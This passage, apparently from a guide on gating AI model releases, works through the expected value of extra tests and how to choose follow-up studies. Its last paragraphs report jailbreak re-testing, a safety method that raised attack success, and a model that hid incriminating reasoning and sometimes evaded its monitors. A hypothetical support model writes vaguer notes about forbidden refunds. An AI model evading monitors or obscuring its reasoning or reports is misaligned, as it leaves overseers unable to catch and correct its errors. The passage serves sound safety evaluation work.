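Holding the candidate is better, although it is probably acceptable. With these stakes, promoting it without more evidence is better than holding it only if the probability that it is acceptable is above 80%.

Now suppose the team can run a further test that passes 90% of acceptable models and 10% of unacceptable ones. If it promotes the candidate only after a pass, the expected value is

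0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 40 = 6.3 − 1.2 = 5.1

The best choice without the test is worth 0, so the test is worth running if it costs less than 5.1. A pass raises the probability that the candidate is acceptable from 70% to about 95%, and a failure lowers it to about 21%.

Even a good test is useful only if its result could change the team's decision. For this test, that requires an initial probability between about 31% and 97%. Below that range, the team should hold even after a pass, and above it, the expected value would favour promotion even after a failure.

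Testing also delays the release. If the candidate would stay in service for ten months and the test takes one month, the team loses about a tenth of the 5.1, or roughly 0.5.

The 70% is hard to estimate. The team can't get it from a significance test, but it can look at how often similar candidates turned out to be acceptable and check whether the decision changes at 60% or 80%. The calculation helps the team decide whether to spend more on a candidate, but the candidate still has to pass the non-inferiority test and every hard limit before promotion. Otherwise, a manager could bypass the gate by raising the estimate from 70% to 85%.

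### Choosing the next study

The same reasoning helps the team choose between studies. The team should ask what it would do after each possible result, and drop any study for which the answer is always the same.

| Study of the support candidate | Result that would change the decision |
|---|---|
| Score 1,000 more support tickets | None, because the eight-point gain isn't in doubt |
| Have people label both models' flagged answers and a sample of the rest | The rise in attack success was mostly false alarms |
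| Run the filter on the candidate's new failures | The filter stops nearly all of them |
| Train again without the refund transcripts | The loss disappears and most of the gain remains |

A less accurate test can be the better choice if it costs less. Suppose the test worth 5.1 costs 3, for a net value of 2.1. Another test costs 0.5 and passes 80% of acceptable models and 20% of unacceptable ones. It is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 40 = 3.2, for a net value of 2.7, so the team should prefer it.

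Before it starts, the team should write down when it will stop, because people who have already worked on a model for two months will usually find a reason to continue. For the labelling study, the rule might be to label 600 answers from each model, then take the candidate back through the gate with fresh prompts if the confirmed rise is below one point, and start a repair otherwise. The team might also allow at most two repairs and abandon the candidate if both fail.

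A repaired model needs to go through the whole gate again, including the tests that the original candidate passed, because a method meant to improve safety can leave a model easier to attack than ordinary training does. Goel and colleagues tested constrained fine-tuning, which protects the first few tokens of each answer. On Qwen2.5 3B, it gave the highest mathematics accuracy of the methods they compared, at 72.9%, but attack success was 20.0%, compared with 14.0% after ordinary training.

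The full gate should include old attacks as well as new ones. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra and used automated attackers to search for new ones. A model can improve on the main safety measures and still get worse elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better at resisting jailbreaks but less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra also sometimes evaded its monitors in tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so. The support team would have a similar problem if its repaired model granted fewer forbidden refunds but wrote vaguer notes about the ones it did grant, because staff rely on those notes to find the mistakes.
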